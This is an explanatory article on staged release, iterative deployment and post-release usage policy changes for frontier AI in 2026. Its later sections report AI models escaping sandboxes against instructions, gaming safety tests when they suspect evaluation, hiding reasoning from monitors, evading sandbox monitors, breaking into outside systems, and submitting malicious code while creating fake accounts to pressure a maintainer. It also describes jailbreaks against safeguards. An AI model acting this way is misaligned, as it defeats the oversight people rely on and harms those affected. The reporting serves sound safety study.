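# Iterative deployment of frontier AI systems and changes to their usage policies after release

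## What it means to release an AI model and set rules for its use

A developer releases an AI model when it lets people outside the company use it. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, release is seldom a single event. In a staged release, the developer makes one model available in planned steps, often to a few users first and to the public later. In iterative deployment, the developer releases a series of increasingly strong models to the public so that it and society can learn from each before the next arrives. Under either approach, developers keep changing the model and the rules for its use after launch.

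The American company Anthropic did nearly all of this within eight months of 2026. On 7 April it gave selected organisations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for security flaws in important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Roughly 50 organisations had access at first, and on 2 June the company announced about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released a model of the same class to the general public under the name Claude Fable 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Three days after that it suspended Fable 5 for all users because of a US government order, and on 1 July it brought the model back with an additional filter (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). On 8 October it announced a rewritten usage policy that would take effect on 12 November (*2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026).

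### Release, deployment and general availability

Writers on AI use the word "release" in a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, it means opening a model to the public. Anthropic used it this way in an April announcement, which called Mythos Preview "unreleased" but reported that partners had been working with it for several weeks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, also wrote that the company "didn't release" the model and had made it available only to a very restricted set of partners. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, uses the wide sense and places ways of releasing a model on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open.

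The wide sense of "release" suits questions of safety better. If fifty organisations have a model that finds flaws in every major operating system, someone at any of them could misuse it, and each is a source of evidence about what it does. The narrow sense is also called general availability, the point at which any eligible customer can use a model without the developer having selected that customer. Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Fable 5 became generally available on 9 June, though people in countries the company does not serve were still ineligible.

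Deployment means running a model on computers where people or other programs send it requests. It usually comes together with release, but a developer can do one without the other. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search for software flaws for some weeks before it announced the model, and a company that runs a model only for its own staff has also deployed it without releasing it. A developer that publishes a model for download releases it for other people to deploy.

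### Hosted models and open weights

A developer's options after launch depend mostly on where the model's weights are. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and users only send requests and receive answers. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

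A developer can end a user's access to a hosted model, replace the model with another version, or add a new filter. These changes don't affect copies on other people's machines. Solaiman writes that whoever hosts a model can revoke access to it and monitor its use, while downloadable models are hard to track and make it easier for users to weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page and publish a safer version, but existing copies will still work. A company that hosts the model for others may decide to stop offering it, but another host can offer the same weights.

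A model counts as hosted only while its weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage.

This kind of control has a drawback for people who depend on the model. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their work lost it in June with no notice, a risk that nobody who depends on a downloaded model faces. Solaiman also observes that a developer that decides who may use a system adds to the concentration of power in a few well-resourced companies. These are serious reasons to prefer open weights, but a developer can correct a hosted model after launch and can only offer a replacement for an open one.

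### Who has access, what the model will do, what the rules permit

After launching a hosted model, a developer can change three things about it, and news reports often run them together as "restrictions".

Access refers to who can send the model requests. The developer may select organisations one by one, open the model to every paying customer or switch it off. Some changes of access have little to do with danger. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in its subscription plans only until 22 June and charge for it separately after that, because it did not know whether its computers could meet the demand.

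A model's behaviour is how it responds to requests. Developers shape it with safeguards, which are technical measures that limit what a released model will do. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside it, such as classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block those they flag as harmful. Fable 5 came with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier detects such a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

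Who can use a model and how it behaves can vary independently. On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. It also planned a version for selected biologists, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. A statement about what "the model" will or will not do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which users it applies to.

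A developer publishes rules for what users may and may not do with its model in a usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy. The rules apply regardless of what the model can or will do for users, and changing them does not change any software.

The three work differently on the same request. For example, an engineer might want to paste in a payment server's code and ask for a flaw that would let an outsider break in.

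In May 2026 the engineer wanted to send this request to Mythos Preview, but the engineer's employer was not among the selected organisations. The request never reached the model, so its wording and purpose made no difference.

By July the engineer could use Fable 5, but its classifiers would have blocked the request. Anthropic treats a search for vulnerabilities as ambiguous because both defenders and attackers do it, and it set the classifiers to block ambiguous requests along with many that are probably harmless. Opus 4.8 would have answered instead, so the engineer would still have received some help, though not from the strongest model.

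Now suppose the engineer moves to a firm with access to Mythos 5, where no cybersecurity safeguard blocks the request and the model answers in full. The engineer is still bound by Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which prohibits discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorisation. Users may test systems that they own or operate, or that the owner has agreed to let them test. The work is therefore legitimate if the payment server belongs to the engineer's firm, but the same request, with the same answer, breaks the rules if the server belongs to a competitor who knows nothing about it. Nothing stops the breach as it happens, but Anthropic's staff may detect it later and warn the user, or restrict access by slowing, suspending or closing the account.

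Each method depends on a different kind of fact. Selecting users requires knowing who they are, while a classifier has only the text of the exchange. The rule depends on whether the owner gave permission, which the conversation may not show. The three will therefore disagree in ordinary cases, and Anthropic allows for this by telling users in the policy that a block is not in itself a sign of a violation. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) draws a similar line between acceptable use policies, which apply to users' behaviour, and model behaviour policies, which apply to the model's. The second kind is generally broader. For example, many developers train their models to be polite but have no rule against using them to write something rude.

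Usage rules and safeguards remain distinct even when a developer changes both at once. On 8 December 2026, Anthropic banned the use of Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography and extended its safeguards to cover such work. It warned in *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* that the safeguards might also block work that the new rule permits, including designing new cryptography and some number theory research.

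Adding a classifier affects honest users differently from adding a rule. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July blocks the technique it targets in more than 99% of cases, by the company's figures, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. A new rule would not have interrupted honest programmers in this way, but it would have done little to stop someone who had already decided to ignore the rules.

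### The documents, and whom each one binds

Two of the documents associated with a release concern the developer's own conduct. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic published one even for Mythos Preview, which it called unreleased. System cards grew out of model cards, which are shorter statements of a model's intended uses and limits. Klyman points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences and terms of service do not generally refer to them, so describing a use as out of scope in a card does not forbid it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the adoption of such documents as uneven. Cards can also become outdated. The one published with Fable 5 on 9 June could not include an evaluation of a classifier that Anthropic trained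 later that month.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which protections each dangerous capability requires before a model is released. It might provide that the developer will not release a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon until certain filters work. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The main difference from a usage policy is that a safety framework applies to the developer rather than to users.

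The usage policy is addressed to users. Anthropic's covers anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who use Claude through a cloud provider or inside another company's app. Klyman explains that developers make their prohibitions binding by including them in their terms of service or in a model's licence. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey, 15 placed their restrictions in the terms of service, 10 had a standalone policy and 5 used a model licence. The licence matters most for open weights, because people can download a model without having an account that the developer could close.

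The terms of service are the general contract between a developer and its customers. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the acceptable use policy and state that a person agrees to the terms by using the service. A negotiated contract is with one customer, and its restrictions can differ from the published ones.

| Document | Whom it binds | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
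| System card | Nobody; it is a report | The developer publishes a revision |
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer revises it |
| Usage policy | Users, through the terms or licence that include it | The developer revises it |
| Terms of service | The developer and its customers | The developer writes new terms; customers accept them or leave |
| Negotiated contract | The developer and one customer | Both sides agree |

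The developer of a hosted model can thus change the list of selected users, the classifiers, the version of the model and the text of the usage policy on its own. Users formally consent to new rules but have no say in the wording. Anthropic has committed to emailing customers when it updates its usage policy or commercial terms, but customers can't veto the changes. The limits on this freedom come from governments, as in June, and from promises the developer has made to particular customers.

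Those promises are also the hardest part for an outsider to see. Developers often distribute their models through cloud companies under custom contracts, and Klyman found it unclear how far such contracts alter the published rules. Anthropic reserves the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers, tailored to each "customer's public mission and legal authorities", if it judges that the restrictions and safeguards together are adequate to limit the harm. The public therefore cannot learn from the usage policy alone which rules apply to a government department that uses the same model.

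## Staged release: ways of widening access step by step

In a staged release, the developer decides whether to take each planned step only after seeing how the last one went. A company that opens a model in one country on Monday and in another on Tuesday, whatever happens on Monday, is following a timetable rather than staging a release. OpenAI (2024), the developer of ChatGPT, wrote in a comment to a US government agency that it had used the term in 2019 for "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with an assessment after each stage.

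The steps can differ in the size of the model, in who may use it or in what its safeguards allow.

### GPT-2: staging by size

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had built four versions and published them for download from smallest to largest over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Larger versions generally wrote more reliably, so OpenAI wanted to see what people did with a small one before deciding whether to release the next.

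Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four outside institutions access for research, either under a non-commercial agreement or through an interface that let them generate text without having a copy of the model. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after the model was trained further on a specialised subject.

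Detection mattered because OpenAI could not recall a version once it was out. In May the company released outputs from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding, so that others could build detectors for models they did not yet have. The Cornell work suggested that each increase in model size made less difference to whether human readers could spot the text, which was a reason to expect little extra harm from the largest version. Later models still warranted concern, since Solaiman observed in 2023 that detection tools perform worse as the models they target improve.

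OpenAI's staff also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, and a few with explicit plans, but no clearly malicious code and no large-scale misuse. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people in them seemed to know little about machine learning. Some discussed spam and phishing, but the staff saw no sign that anyone was writing software for either. Monitoring was much less effective against skilled groups with state backing, which don't plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to such groups, and that it knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

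Examples of real misuse would have affected the timing of later releases and obliged the company to warn the people at risk. The company considered it an open question how a developer should decide when to give such warnings.

The release set off a debate about whether so much caution was necessary. The sceptics' best evidence comes from OpenAI's own study. Its monitoring found very little evidence of misuse, and its staff attributed the talk of misuse to press coverage of the first announcement, so the warning may have attracted some of the people it warned about. Withholding the model also did not stop others from building similar ones. Students at Brown University built and published one, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, then at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. By November OpenAI accepted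 that motivated people could reproduce its results whether or not it released the full model.

In OpenAI's defence, nobody knew this in February, and waiting did fairly little harm because the public had a usable version throughout. The monitoring also can't show that an immediate release would have been harmless, because until November anyone with bad intentions had only the smaller versions and whatever other people had replicated. The delay looks reasonable at first, but it became harder to defend once a similar model was in circulation.

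A more general weakness of staging by size is that small models can be poor guides to large ones. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, describe emergent capabilities, which appear in larger models but not in smaller ones with similar training. If a dangerous ability is emergent, several months without incident with the smaller versions are no evidence about whether the larger model has it.

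### Staging by audience

OpenAI changed its method with its next model, GPT-3, which was much more capable. In 2020 the company offered it only through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. OpenAI planned to broaden access over time and could narrow it again if harmful uses appeared. It chose this method for both safety and income.

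On Solaiman's six-level scale, staged release comes between fully closed models and hosted ones. It fits awkwardly there because the other five levels describe what people can do with a model at a given moment, while staging is a movement from one level to another. Solaiman puts GPT-2 under staged release because of how it launched, but adds that it might count as downloadable today. The scale is more useful for showing the tradeoff in each move, since a more open model is easier for outsiders to examine but harder for the developer to control. Solaiman also treats gating, in which people at the developer select users, as a separate choice from hosting. A developer can select who may download a model, or open a hosted chatbot to everyone.

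The researcher Toby Shevlane named the technical side of this control "structured access". Gipiškis and colleagues define it as limiting users' direct access to a model's parameters by routing all use through a central point such as an API, where the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off users. Structured access does not require stages, since a developer can open an API to everyone on the first day. GPT-2 was released in stages without structured access, because users could download the model.

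Between steps, the developer learns how people use the model and which faults its own testers missed. A fault does less damage among fifty customers than among millions, and the developer can update or withdraw the model with little disruption while few people depend on it. The developer would have good reason to stop widening access if it found a serious vulnerability it could not fix, or if customers it had chosen itself misused the model.

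However, users selected for early access are not representative of the public. The first outside users of Claude Mythos Preview were organisations that defend important software, and they had little reason to try to misuse the model as a criminal would. Their experience is therefore much better evidence of the model's usefulness to defenders than of how well it would resist misuse after a public release.

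Keeping to the planned sequence can also be difficult. When Stable Diffusion's weights leaked after 12 days, Stability AI lost the rest of the hosted stage and the chance to use it for study and safety work. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that as more people get access to the weights, the risk of such a leak grows and its source becomes harder to identify. Solaiman considers gated downloads unreliable because researchers share things within their own circles. People with access to a gated hosted model can still share a password or a screen, but they have no copy of the model to pass on.

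### Fable and Mythos: staging by safeguards

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models show how a developer can stage a release without using a smaller model or excluding the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes the two as configurations of one model, so the company can widen access by loosening the safeguards on Fable or approving more users for Mythos.

Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5, the public version, as soon as it safely could, even if that meant overly broad safeguards. It therefore began by sending most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, which, Axios noted, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones. The company was particularly concerned about a test in which Mythos-class models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that carries gene therapies into the body. The models outperformed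 specialised protein models without any specific training for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

To monitor the safeguards after launch, Anthropic required 30-day storage of all traffic to Mythos-class models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify harmless requests blocked by mistake. Outside testers had already spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults, without producing a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across the board. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a more specific jailbreak prompted the US export controls that led to the release being suspended in June.

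Users meanwhile complained about the false alarms, which became a running joke. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier flags. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that about 85% fewer biology requests would now go to a weaker model. Anthropic later described the figure more narrowly in *Made with Fable 5.1*, saying that the safeguards trigger 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, and that research and development in the life sciences still goes to an Opus model.

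Version 5.1, released on 1 September, also loosened the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable would now look for software vulnerabilities but would not write code to exploit them. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in its programming tool, Claude Code. The engineer with the payment server could now probably get an answer from Fable itself. Requests for penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with the owner's consent to test its defences, still went to an Opus model.

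Because the two versions share one model, outsiders can see some of the performance lost to the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, scored 55.8%.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for version 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Access to Mythos had become wider and more regular by then. Mythos 5 went to existing partners in June, and Mythos 5.1 was available at launch only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two standing programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply.

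With this form of staging, the discovery of a reliable way around Fable's safeguards would be a reason to stop loosening them, or to tighten them again. Another reason would be that a classifier can't separate harmless requests from harmful ones in some field. In that case, the developer can open the field only to people it has checked.

### Vetted access for security work

Those checks now follow a formal procedure. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set out a plan to widen its existing programme on the Opus and Sonnet models first and add Mythos-class models later. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October, when the company split it into three levels.

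| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

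Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organisation must attest to security measures that include background checks and provide evidence of competence, such as a testing accreditation or staff with recognised certificates. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems, and a firm must apply again to use the model for clients. Extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data are prohibited at every tier. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

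OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa (2026), a site about software security, reports that the company restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on 30 April. The site's author had also applied to Anthropic's programme, and described being blocked in the morning and approved in the afternoon, the only difference being that Anthropic now knew who the applicant was.

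Some practitioners dislike the procedure. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares it to the checks that banks run on their customers. Banks learn what activity is normal for each customer, investigate departures from it, and put some customers under extra scrutiny from the outset. Anthropic gives that extra scrutiny to offensive security work, even though much of it is legal and makes software safer. Helton is also unsure whether the company acts out of concern for safety or to avoid liability for breaches that its models make easier.

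The motive matters less than whether the checks separate attackers from defenders, which they probably do only in part. An accreditation shows that a firm is established and competent, but not what one of its employees will do with the model next month. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain data, which is meant to cover that gap. The checks also exclude some of the right people, since an independent researcher can't get beyond Defense Access, however skilled.

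### Queues, previews and internal use

Developers sometimes widen access gradually for reasons unrelated to risk. Anthropic described its two-week inclusion of Fable 5 in subscriptions as a rollout "in stages", but the inclusion depended on computing capacity, and how subscribers used the model was not going to decide what came next. If a developer would admit everyone on a waiting list as soon as it had enough computing capacity, any safety benefit from the slow start is accidental.

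A release labelled "preview" may or may not be staged. Claude Mythos Preview went only to selected organisations and came before a wider release of similar models. But a chatbot that millions of people can open is generally available even if it has "preview" beside its name, and the label mainly serves as a warning that it may change. Its release is staged only if the developer is still holding something back, such as a function or a looser set of safeguards, and will decide whether to release it based on what happens.

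A model used only by the developer's staff is fully closed on Solaiman's scale, so internal use is not a stage of release. It can still inform the decision to release, and Anthropic drew on an internal pilot when it assessed version 5.1. But staff are few and known to the company, so an uneventful pilot is weak evidence that strangers won't misuse the model. It is better evidence about whether the model misbehaves, for instance by bypassing an approval it should have waited for. That risk exists inside the company even if the model is never released.

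### When each release is a small advance

Staging makes users wait, and it may achieve little when a new model is only slightly better than those already on the market. Anyone who wanted to misuse it could do nearly as much with a rival's product. A developer that tests thoroughly, leaves a margin for error and monitors use should catch most of the remaining problems without staging. The case against staging is weaker if the testing is poor, or if models are close to the point where a small improvement would make catastrophic misuse possible. It also doesn't justify publishing a model's weights immediately, because the developer could not act on anything it learned afterwards.

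Anthropic's later releases partly follow this reasoning. In the company's tests for chemical and biological risks, Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but did not reach the next risk tier in Anthropic's safety framework, so the company kept the same restrictions on research biology. It released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 to the public on the day it announced them, without repeating the earlier two-month period when only selected organisations had a model of that class.

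Small advances add up, though. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 24.7% in version 5, 52.6% in version 5.1 and 74.6% in version 5.2, all within five months. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it could make large advances overall without ever finding a reason to slow down. It would do better to compare each new model with the last one it released in stages.

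## The argument for iterative deployment, premise by premise

Unlike staged release, which concerns one model, iterative deployment concerns a series of models. The developer uses what it learns from each model to build, test and protect the next.

A developer can release one model in stages without practicing iterative deployment across successive models, and the reverse is also possible. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but it opened ChatGPT to the public in a single step in November 2022 and drew lessons from it for later models. The company sometimes blurs the two practices. In July 2026 it credited iterative deployment with exposing faults in a model that only its own staff could use, although it had only restricted, paused and restored access to that one model.

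OpenAI has made the main public case for the policy in two statements, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* from 2023 and *How we think about safety and alignment* from 2025. Both concern the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company described in 2023 as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI did not set the case out as a formal argument, but it rests on six premises:

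- Capability grows gradually.
- Real use reveals what tests miss.
- Lessons from one model carry over to the next.
- The harm done in the meantime is limited and repairable.
- Society adapts between one model and the next.
- The developer will slow down or withhold a model when the lessons are bad.

If all six premises hold, releasing models one after another is safer than building in private and releasing a very powerful model at the end. OpenAI wanted to avoid having, in its words, "one shot to get it right".

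### Gradual progress and the dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive suddenly. If it did, a developer could learn little from today's models and could only practice for its arrival by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. By 2025, the company saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

Past progress gives this view some support. According to OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), AI went within a few years from doing software engineering tasks that take a person a few seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour. Developers released many models along the way, which anyone could study. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander restated the argument that people prepare better for very powerful AI, technically and politically, when change is gradual and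 they have concrete systems to think about.

OpenAI had cited its initial refusal to release GPT-2 as an example of the "outsized caution" that suited its older view. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of its 2019 study of the GPT-2 release, objected that the model had deserved the caution and that its release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment as OpenAI practises it today. He also argued, as Fortune (2025) reported, that the new statement subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

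Brundage's account of the history is more convincing than OpenAI's. OpenAI's stated worries in 2019 were about what people might do with GPT-2 itself, and none of them depended on AGI arriving suddenly. OpenAI can answer that its monitoring found hardly any misuse, so its caution exceeded the danger, but it learned this only by waiting and monitoring. The complaint about the burden of proof is harder to settle, since OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Still, treating GPT-2 as a false alarm gives OpenAI a reason to discount the next warning.

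Progress that is gradual on average can still include jumps in the abilities that matter most for safety. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, found one such jump in its research for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing down any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that AISI estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models AISI had tested earlier got no further than six-minute problems. This matters because developers rely on reading a model's written working to monitor what it is doing.

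OpenAI does not expect an even pace to last either. In 2023 it thought that even if the transition began slowly, its final stages would probably go quickly, once AI could speed up its own development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the next few years are likely to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". The company's researchers were already running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The need for human help still slowed the process, however. More than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once.

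Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that progress can be both continuous and fast, and that frequent releases divide it into smaller steps. The public sees those smaller steps only if developers keep releasing their most capable models. By November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. If that gap widens, the public will experience progress in a few large steps, even if it looks gradual inside the companies.

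### What real use reveals

OpenAI's best evidence for learning from use comes from a model it built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff began to use it. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually gave up and returned to the user. This one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment that limits what a model can reach. Once, it was told to report its results only in the company's messaging system, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on a public website.

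OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to keep following its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session, because a series of harmless-looking actions can lead to something the user would never have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious circumvention.

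The episode is good evidence that use exposes faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence for releasing models to the public, since everyone who used this model worked at OpenAI. Public release adds people who want to misuse a model and tasks that nobody at the company would think of.

The case for learning from use looks even stronger if models can recognise tests. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its launch, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it will act after release, and observing it in real use becomes more informative than testing it.

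But the developer has only test results to go on when it decides whether to release a model, and the less they show, the greater the risk to its first users. A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort what the developer sees after release, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test might do the same when it suspects a monitor. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching.

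The 96% figure measures suspicion, and a model may suspect a test and still act as it would have otherwise. There is less evidence about how suspicion affects behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one task.

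Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal activity. It judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Anthropic and AISI have also disagreed over whether newer models behave better in tests because their training has improved or because they notice the test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Chinese developers will face the same question. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that their models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few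 months.

Learning from use also depends on noticing what a model does, and that is getting harder. AISI asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one in six runs overall. AISI tested a pre-launch version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. So monitoring of real use still works, but it misses more than it did a few models ago.

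### Whether the lessons carry over

Jailbreaks provide some of the best evidence that developers learn from one model to the next. Between two generations of models, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, which the UK government describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The testers could still bypass every system they tested in some way. The figure does not show how much the developers had learned from public use and how much from testers like AISI's.

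OpenAI wrote in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, especially when the training methods change. For example, its controls on single actions suited assistants that worked for minutes but were inadequate for a model that worked for days.

A more important method is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before they answer. OpenAI decided to train its models on their results and not on this written reasoning, so that they would have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there and a monitor could detect them. Pachocki calls this OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work, meaning its methods for making a model try to do the right thing by human standards. But the company's evaluations indicate that it can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models increasingly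 mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any.

AISI's measurements show the same trend. Recent models were more reliable than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In May 2026 AISI had predicted that the foundations of oversight would erode. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the relevant properties have weakened faster than they anticipated. The trend is hard to dismiss because both OpenAI, a developer, and AISI, an outside tester, describe it.

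Some lessons from deployment should last longer than others. People who run scams or write malware want much the same things from each new model, so what a developer learns about its users stays useful. Practices such as pausing access and turning each failure into a test should also carry over to new models. Knowledge of how a model behaves is more likely to become outdated. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many of today's schemes would then "go out the window". Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to keep up with intelligence.

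### How much harm a developer can undo

A developer can reverse much of what goes wrong with a hosted model. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI restored an earlier version within days. Many of the faults people find in chatbots can be reversed in a similar way, and waiting years to release the models would have been an excessive precaution against them.

OpenAI's confidence about the most severe risks, though, depended on its models' limited capabilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 said that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but that OpenAI was "on the cusp" of systems that could. Sixteen months later, OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

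Repair also depends on somebody noticing the damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened in partner-built tests where Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July. It didn't find the fourth, a break-in from January, until August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

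Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted but still treated the incident as serious.

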